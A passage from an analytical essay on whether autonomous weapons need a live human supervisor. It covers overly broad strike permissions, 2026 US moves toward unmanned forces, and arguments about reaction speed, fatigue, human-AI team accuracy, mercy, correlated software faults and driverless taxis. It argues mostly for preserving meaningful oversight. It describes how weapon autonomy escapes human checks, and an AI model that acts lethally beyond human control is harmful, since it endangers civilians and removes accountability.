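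The article also describes a hypothetical weapon that recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but mistakes one in ten school buses for an armoured vehicle. If it came across 20 buses during the day, it would misidentify two on average. The commander could use it only at night, keep it 500 feet away from schools and choose a smaller warhead. These limits make the weapon much less likely to encounter a bus with children on board, although they don't improve its ability to recognise one.

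A permission is too broad if the signer cannot describe the worst attack it allows and explain why that attack would be acceptable. Some signs of this are easy to check:

- The area includes places where the signer would give different answers, such as a field and a market.
- The permission outlasts the facts behind it, such as a curfew or a closed air route.
- The target description also fits civilians, or objects such as bridges that are lawful targets only in some circumstances.
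- It sets no limit on the number of attacks or the harm to bystanders.
- Nobody can withdraw it early, and the signer has not allowed for that.

One of Deveraux's own examples fails this test. He suggests that drones over an enemy supply route might be allowed to attack any group of three or more vehicles. Three cars of people fleeing the fighting would match that description, as would an aid convoy. For another mission, he suggests allowing attacks only on armoured or tracked vehicles. That rule is much safer, though it would still allow an attack on a farmer's bulldozer, which has tracks.

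Confining a weapon to a narrow area may not give people enough control over an attack on land. Britain's Brimstone missile could search for targets by itself inside an area set by its operator. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that an early version, which worked only in this way, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for laser guidance so that a person could select the target.

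## Weigh the case for removing the supervisor

The Royal Air Force wanted a person to select Brimstone's targets, but much of the pressure on armed forces now is to remove that person. They are buying far more unmanned weapons than their people can supervise, and their enemies have become good at cutting the radio links that supervisors depend on. Some officers and scholars therefore argue that certain weapons should operate without a supervisor.

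### The pressure in late 2026

On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and aims for initial operations by 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs a law from Congress, but the memo says the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass one. The command's mission statement calls for building cheap unmanned forces quickly and in large numbers but does not mention who will supervise them.

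Large numbers of drones alone make supervision difficult. At 10.5 people per seat, an army that kept 1,000 drones in the air around the clock would need 10,500 people to give each drone its own supervisor, or 1,050 if each supervisor handled ten drones. The memo also sets a 4 December deadline for the project behind the command to direct the services on career fields for robotics, which suggests that the specialists are not yet in place.

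The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor them and "take corrective action as needed". An officer who reviewed overnight strikes the next morning and then changed a setting could arguably meet this requirement. The phrase "human oversight" appears once in the public text, in a criticism of competitors for neglecting it. The memorandum holds commanders accountable for civil liberties and privacy, but not for mistaken strikes.

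None of this is a policy of removing people. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", a stronger commitment than Directive 3000.09 makes. But the Pentagon does not want suppliers to rule out removing them. In February and March it took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

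In Ukraine, jamming often cuts a supervisor off from her drone even when no one has decided to remove her, so both sides have fielded drones that can finish an attack without a radio link. The pilot picks a target on the video feed and software steers the drone over the last stretch, when the pilot can no longer call off the attack. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Russia's V2U drone can apparently search for and select targets by itself, according to Ukrainian military intelligence in 2025, though Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming.

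Jamming does not always force this choice. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot disrupt. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but it keeps the pilot in control until impact.

Diplomatic statements point towards keeping people involved. In May, China and the United States agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that presidents Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In a fuller version of his remarks, he also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military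 AI*, 2026).

Bessent described the agreement to CNBC after he returned from the talks in Shenzhen. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. The word "major" is vague. One drone attacking one truck is hardly a major military action, so a country could remove the supervisors from thousands of small strikes and still claim to honour the agreement.

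### Too slow or too tired

People are too slow to respond to some threats. Active protection systems on tanks shoot down incoming rockets in a fraction of a second, which leaves no time for a person to approve the shot. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, points out that a rule requiring direct human control over every attack would ban these systems, along with many missile defences that few people object to.

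That is enough to justify removing the supervisor from defences against incoming weapons, within narrow limits. It does not apply to attacks whose speed the attacker has chosen. Most of the thousand targets that American forces struck in Iran in one day presumably posed no threat within the next minute. If reviewers cannot keep up with a list of buildings, the commander can strike fewer per day.

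The argument from human weakness is broader. Heller (2023), an international law scholar, says critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately and reasons well. Real soldiers get frightened and angry, and a supervisor in the eleventh hour of a night shift misses things. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that well-designed autonomous weapons can make the use of force more ethical when their operators know the law. Bo (2025) replies to Heller that comparing humans with machines is itself flawed, and disputes the prediction that machines will be far more accurate.

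Whoever is right about future machines, tiredness is a poor reason to remove people, because sleep cures it. A fair test would compare the machine with a rested team that has enough time for each case. If an army compares it with an exhausted supervisor, the result reflects how the army schedules its staff. Removal is justified only if the army has tried shorter watches, more staff and a lower tempo, and supervisors still cannot do the job. Even then, the army needs rested people to set the weapon's limits and check its results.

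### Blame without control

A supervisor who cannot effectively intervene may still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that folds in a crash, the supervisor absorbs the damage and protects the system's makers and managers. The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS put responsibility for lawful use on "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself". That is reasonable if the operator could have stopped the strike, but unfair if she had four seconds and a red box to look at.

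The best-known civilian case is less clear-cut. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and federal investigators criticised it for doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

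She did have some control, since she could have braked had she been watching. But her employer had given her a job that people do badly, according to decades of vigilance research, and left her to do it alone. People in such posts also risk more than legal blame. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article on soldiers who work closely with machines, warns that these soldiers may suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress over a part they played in harm.

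Removing the supervisor would spare her all this without making anyone on the ground safer. The organisation would do better to give her real control, or to assign responsibility to the person who set the tempo and the roster. Investigators of a bad strike should therefore ask whether the supervisor could have caught the error before they ask why she didn't.

### When a person makes a good machine worse

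Advocates of removal can also point to a 2024 analysis in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by about half a standard deviation.

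Another 2024 study found the same pattern among doctors, who gained little from access to a model that outscored them. Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians a set of difficult cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% and those with ordinary reference tools scored 74%, while GPT-4 by itself scored about 90%.

A supervisor helps an accurate machine only if somebody can tell which of them is right when they disagree. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right in 72% of cases, both are wrong in 2%, and they disagree in the other 26%. If a second reviewer settles a share x of the disagreements correctly, the overall accuracy is

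72% + 26% × x

Always siding with the machine settles 69% of the disagreements correctly and gives an overall accuracy of 90%. The second reviewer has to settle more than 69% correctly to improve on this. A reviewer who settles 90% correctly raises overall accuracy to 95%, which is higher than either the supervisor or the machine could reach alone, while one who tosses a coin lowers it to 85%.

How the work is divided also matters. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women, software sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the rest, with suspicious areas marked. This method found 29% more cancers than ordinary double reading and required 44% fewer readings, according to results published in 2025. Software can therefore save a great deal of human time without taking the decision. The trial cannot show that the radiologists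 were necessary, because it did not test the software alone.

These findings seriously challenge the view that a human check can only help. They support removing the supervisor where the machine is clearly more accurate, both kinds of mistake do about equal harm, and nobody has time to look into disagreements. A targeting cell seldom meets the second condition. As the override calculation showed, even a mediocre supervisor is worth keeping when a missed error kills bystanders and a needless objection only lets a truck escape. Most of the pooled experiments measured accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake equally.

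### Wood's argument for control without a supervisor

Wood accepts that weapons must be under meaningful human control but denies that this requires anyone to watch them. His example is a thermostat. He sets it to 72°F in the morning, and it heats or cools his office without him. He controls it because it carries out his intention, even if he cannot reach the dial again until the next day.

A weapon can carry out a commander's intention if it has tight advance limits on place, time and target. Its hardware also limits it, since a drone with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it only at night. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and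 the "firing loop", in which the weapon follows them, and control requires people in the policy loop.

He is more worried about some systems that keep a person in the firing loop. He calls a machine "will-extending" if it carries out a decision its user has made, and "will-offloading" if the user lets it decide for her. His main example of offloading is software that recommends targets, because its suggestion comes first and influences everything she thinks afterwards. By this standard, the night-shift supervisor with her two hundred approvals may have less control than an officer who sends a well-understood weapon against tanks in an otherwise empty valley and does not supervise it afterwards.

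That comparison is the most valuable part of his argument. Deveraux similarly warns the Pentagon not to fixate on what an operator can do after launch. But Wood also says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is merely using it with criminal negligence. Control in that sense identifies whom to blame but does little to protect the people the bullets might hit. It is also weaker than the ability to change what the system does, which people lose once they can't recall the weapon.

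His contrast between the two kinds of system is also weaker than it looks. A commander can accept a search area suggested by software as thoughtlessly as a supervisor accepts a target, and then nobody has carefully considered the limits on the weapon. Wood allows for some of this. He assumes that users act in good faith and know the weapon well, excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and says he is not making a positive case for autonomous weapons. Under those conditions, his argument supports short, narrow missions without a live supervisor. It does not justify giving up a working link and a rested person who could still cancel the attack.

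### The freedom not to shoot

Another objection would hold even if machines obeyed the law better than people. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, start from the fact that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never oblige them to. They cite George Orwell, who could lawfully have shot an enemy in the Spanish Civil War but held fire. The man was running along a trench holding up his trousers, and Orwell did not feel like shooting him.

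A machine that attacks every lawful target removes the possibility that a person will choose to spare one. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that this harms the human dignity of both attacker and target, since the attacker loses that choice and the target loses the hope of being spared. It could also make wars bloodier, because armies have always left many lawful targets alone and a force of autonomous weapons might attack all of them.

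Critics reply that soldiers who are free to show mercy are also free to be cruel and take revenge. Shany and Shereshevsky therefore base their case on the value of the choice itself rather than on compassion. They concede that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh that value, and that machines might one day imitate restraint, but they see little sign that states plan to build such machines.

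Their argument does not apply to a battery that shoots down missiles, because a missile has nobody aboard to spare. It is strongest when the target is a person, but even then it supports keeping a supervisor only if she is able to hesitate. Someone who approves a strike every few seconds, half asleep, is no more likely than a machine to spare the target. The argument therefore supports slowing the system and keeping the supervisor rested at least as much as it supports having a human at the console.

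Surrender raises the same problem in law, since soldiers may not attack someone who has clearly given up. Near Bakhmut in 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to live. The drone's crew saw him on the video feed, dropped him a note and led him to their lines. A weapon that attacks only tanks avoids most such cases, but the crew of a damaged tank may be climbing out with their hands up when the weapon arrives.

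### Ramos's wrong order

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement by describing his own mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost in eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour battle. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

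The hour alone does not show that exhaustion was to blame. Ramos says every input he had pointed the same way, which might well have misled a rested officer too, and might have misled a machine with the same inputs. He thinks software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions could have changed the outcome, and he wants soldiers to have it, but he objects to letting it make the decision.

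Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where little can confuse them. In close combat on the ground, he argues, a figure in a window could be hanging up laundry or preparing to shoot, and someone has to infer which from the context. His claim that AI "structurally cannot" do this is a prediction about technology and may turn out to be wrong, but his practical point holds for now. His error is an argument for better information, such as a reliable display of where friendly troops are. It gives no reason to think a weapon deciding alone on that ridge would have done better.

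### Errors that repeat, and wars that speed up

A tired supervisor's mistakes affect only the weapons she supervises, whereas a software fault can affect every weapon that runs the same version. Suppose each of 1,000 crews has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target on a given day, independently of the others. About ten will do so each day, and the chance of more than thirty is below one in a million. Now suppose 1,000 drones share one program, and on 1% of days something, such as a new paint scheme on ambulances, causes them all to attack the wrong target. The average is still ten wrong attacks a day, but a thousand happen on the same day, perhaps before anyone has understood the cause. An enemy who finds out what triggers the fault can also choose when it happens.

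People's errors are not fully independent either, as the Patriot crews showed when they all learned to trust the same display. A software fault also needs to be repaired only once. The risk is therefore mainly a reason to have someone watch the whole fleet and be able to halt it, and to introduce new software to a few units first. One such supervisor may prevent more harm than a hundred who each approve single strikes. *Crimes of Dispassion* raises the broader worry that the scale and speed of AI weapons could make killing more systematic, as it was in some of history's worst atrocities.

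Fast weapons could also start or widen a war without anyone intending it. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. His decision does not show that people are generally reliable in such moments, since the captain of the Vincennes also had minutes to think and shot down an airliner. But Petrov had time to doubt the warning, and a system that retaliated within seconds would have given him none. In a wargame that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation described in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single game can show that this could happen, but not how likely it is. It suggests delaying any attack that could widen the conflict, and a supervisor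 who approves everything at machine speed would not provide that delay.

Legal responsibility is a weaker objection to removing the supervisor than it first appears. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a commander who launched a well-tested weapon in good faith may have committed no crime if it hits a school. The same is usually true of a supervisor who makes an honest mistake. Adding a powerless supervisor gives prosecutors someone to name but does not close this gap in accountability. Bo disputes that such gaps are inevitable, with or without AI. States can narrow them by recording who set each limit and who approved the weapon for use.

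### What driverless taxis show

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of companies removing a supervisor from a dangerous machine. One reason was that people supervised the cars poorly. In 2013 Google let employees use its self-driving cars on motorways on condition that they kept watching the road. Cameras recorded them putting on make-up, using their phones and, in one case, sleeping. Google abandoned the idea of a car that hands control back to its driver and set out to build one that would not need a driver.

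Its successor, Waymo, got there in stages. It tested for years with trained safety drivers, began removing them in a suburb of Phoenix in 2017, and opened driverless rides to the public there in 2020. It has since expanded city by city, usually testing with safety drivers first, then carrying its own employees, then the public.

Waymo's driverless cars have a good crash record. In 2025 the company's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and estimated 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. In 2026 Waymo reported a reduction of roughly 90% over about 170 million miles driven to the end of 2025. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it has published its methods and must report crashes to the federal government. The mileage is still too low for a useful comparison of deaths, because human drivers would kill about two people in 170 million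 miles at the average American rate.

The same fleet has repeated its errors. In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes because the software misjudged how a truck moves when towed at an angle. Few human drivers would hit a truck that a colleague had just hit. In late 2025, the company recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars after some of them had driven past stopped school buses in Austin. But a software update can correct that many cars overnight, much faster than instructors could retrain as many human drivers.

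Waymo's driverless service also still relies on people. In February 2026 the company told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They respond to queries from the cars, such as whether a road is closed, while the car continues to steer and brake itself. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, the cars sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stopped and blocked junctions.

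Driverless taxis offer only a limited lesson for weapons. A taxi that cannot interpret its surroundings can usually stop with little danger, but a ship under attack has no equivalent safe option. Deception is also an ordinary part of war, whereas other motorists rarely try to deceive a taxi. Taxi companies learn about their mistakes because people in other cars call the police, but after an air strike the attacker may never learn who was in the building.

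The largest difference is the amount of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements, an army would need about 3,000 engagements in a row without an error. Patriot batteries engaged 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of which were friendly aircraft.

An army could gather evidence faster by letting the software make its choices without firing, while a rested team with plenty of time decides each case separately. At 20 proposals an hour, 3,000 cases would take 150 hours. Establishing the truth about each one would take much longer, and the same decoy could fool both the team and the software. Such a trial is still the nearest equivalent to Waymo's years with safety drivers, and it requires more supervisors at first. The result would hold only for the conditions of the trial, so the army would need another trial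 if the software was updated, the theatre changed or the enemy repainted its trucks.
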